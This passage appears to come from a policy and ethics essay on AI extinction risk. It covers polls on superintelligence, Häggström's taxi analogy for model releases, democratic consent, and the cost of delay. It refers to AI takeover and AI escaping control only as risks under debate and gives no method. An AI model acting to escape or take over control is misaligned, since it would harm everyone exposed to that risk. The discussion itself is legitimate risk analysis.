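Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a better explanation for this than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in most debates about their own industries, and they usually play down risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

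Their examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but they don't show whether politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. One example is also out of date, since President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Overall, the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns looks weak for public opinion and unproven for budgets.

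Money spent on extinction risk might not otherwise have gone to work on biased algorithms. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. One commenter on Cremer's post thought the money would otherwise have gone to the world's poor. If so, the spending came more at the expense of malaria patients than of people harmed by AI.

Some people in AI safety have the opposite fear, that present harms will distract from extinction risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes commentator Anton Leicht's worry that a popular movement concerned with data centres and child safety would eventually drop extinction risk from its demands.

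### What people say they want

Polls in Britain and the United States suggest that most people want superintelligence to come slowly or not at all. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for the campaign group ControlAI and found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, and 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

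Both organisations campaign against superintelligence, and the wording may have favoured their position, since few people will argue for releasing a machine before anyone has shown it to be safe. The 64% also includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban.

Gallup surveyed adults in the spring of 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with staying ahead of China. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The result is more convincing because the sponsor had no obvious reason to want it. But keeping safety rules is much milder than pausing development.

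In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* summarises earlier surveys that also found more concern than excitement, with many people feeling both equally.

Many people support the AI risk community's policies, but the community's main fear, extinction, does not seem to be their main reason. In a 2025 Seismic poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's results, and with the survey in which Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight social priorities.

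In 2013, in one of the best-known polls on radical life extension, Pew asked Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38% said yes. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. Two-thirds expected that only the wealthy would have access to the treatments. But when Donner and colleagues asked Americans in 2016 how long they would like to live if guaranteed good physical and mental health, most chose 120 years or more. People seem to dislike the prospect of a long decline more than they dislike a long life, as Bostrom supposes.

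Enhancement is less popular. In a 2021 Pew survey, 13% of Americans thought that widespread use of brain implants to improve thinking would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad.

Bostrom's timing model assumes a much stronger wish for long life than Pew found. In its simplest version, people with 1,400 years to gain should wait nine and a half years, until the risk has fallen from 50% to 19%.

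If they instead want to live to about 90, which would give a typical person 60 more years, the same formula implies that they should wait 20 years, until the risk is below 7%. If they want to live to 120, they should wait 15 years and accept a risk of 11%. These figures are rough, and people's wishes might change once they saw a healthy 150-year-old. But they do show that people who want an ordinary lifespan have less reason to hurry than people with transhumanist ambitions.

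None of these polls asked what risk of everyone dying people would accept in return for a longer life, which is the preference that matters most for the calculations. People's answers would also depend on how much they expect from AI, and Anthropic's survey found that the public expects much less than the company's own staff do.

### Häggström's taxi

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5 with a taxi driver's decision whether to jump a bridge that has begun to lift. You are in the taxi with two close relatives, and the driver asks whether he should try the jump, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on the paper.

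Häggström mentions three differences between Altman and the taxi driver. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty to hold back. The second is debatable, because the possible benefits are larger too. A passenger who was bleeding to death might want the driver to jump, and Bostrom thinks humanity is in roughly that position.

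Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a global disaster. He would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. He takes that very seriously, but is unwilling to rule out the release on the calculation alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

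The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström does not state his own limit, but he puts the present risk well into double digits, far above Aaronson's limit.

He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than 50%.

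Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation, but Häggström concludes that this rule can't simply be extended to gambles that affect everyone on Earth. If each person had a veto, one refusal among eight billion would stop any large project, and many such projects have made people richer and healthier. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

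Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks companies would need this consent even if they avoided catastrophe, because success would transform work and the rest of society. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asked for consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

This demand for consent is very hard to meet. Most of the leading companies are American, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's people, and China holds no competitive national elections. The nearest practical equivalent might be a treaty approved by many governments, which would probably take years. Until then, the demand would work as a moratorium, which Häggström would welcome, since he wants strict American regulation followed by binding international agreements.

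### People who die waiting

A moratorium also affects people who have not agreed to it. Some of those who die while it lasts would gladly have taken the gamble on AI. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people put others at risk whenever they drive to work or pass on an infection, so the fact that AI endangers others can't settle the matter by itself.

The driving example helps Häggström more than it seems to. People are allowed to drive without asking every pedestrian because legislatures have set speed limits, required licences and made drivers pay for the damage they do. Most people also benefit from road transport. AI companies would have a similar justification if voters had chosen rules for superintelligence.

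The objection that people will die during a delay is harder to answer, and its importance depends on the size of the risk. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death, about 170,000 a day. A launch with a 1% risk of killing everyone would kill 80 million people in expectation, as many as would die in about 15 months of waiting. At a 10% risk, the equivalent wait is nearly 13 years, and at a one-in-a-million risk it is little more than an hour.

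Someone who is confident that the risk is tiny and the cure perfect therefore has a strong complaint against delay. The complaint is much weaker at the levels of risk Häggström believes in. The comparison also favors haste by assuming that the cure works immediately for everyone, counting a child's death in a failed launch the same as a death at 95, and giving no weight to the end of humanity.

The numbers also omit a moral difference. A ban on superintelligence leaves a dying patient with the illness she already had, whereas a failed launch kills healthy people. Her illness gives her a strong claim to help, but not a right to risk other people's lives.

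Still, a ban would also need public approval, because governments would have to enforce it against people who want the technology. By Häggström's standard, the old and the sick should have a say along with everyone else, and well-informed voters might decide to take the risk.

### When majorities are wrong

Voters might also decide badly. A commenter on the *Democratising Risk* post observed that a few centuries ago most people held abhorrent views about women, animals and other races, and that reformers such as Jeremy Bentham were right to defy the majority. The commenter also asked whether Cremer and Kemp would replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists are also unrepresentative of humanity, with an assembly of people who know nothing about the climate.

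A citizens' assembly would be a poor judge of how much the planet will warm or how likely an AI is to escape control. But climate scientists have no special authority to decide how much people should pay to protect a coastal town, and AI researchers have none to decide what risk of death other people should run for a longer life. Bentham tried to persuade the public and change the law, rather than carry out an irreversible experiment on everyone who disagreed with him.

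The division of labour between experts and voters is less clear for AI than for the climate, because the experts disagree so much. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two sides' median estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 100. Voters would have to decide whom to believe as well as what risk to accept. If they trusted the wrong side, they could approve a reckless launch or refuse a fairly safe one.

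Refusing a technology can do great harm. Countries that rejected nuclear power often burned more coal, and the air pollution killed people. Voters can reverse a refusal at the next election, though too late for those who have died in the meantime, but a launch that killed everyone could never be undone. This is a good reason to require broader agreement for launching than for waiting, much as many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions.

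Even a large majority could not speak for everyone at risk, because children and people not yet born can't vote. Another commenter complained that Cremer and Kemp said nothing about how to include future generations in a democratic decision. An ageing electorate might choose to launch early because its members had little time left, exposing younger people to the same risk when they had far more to lose.
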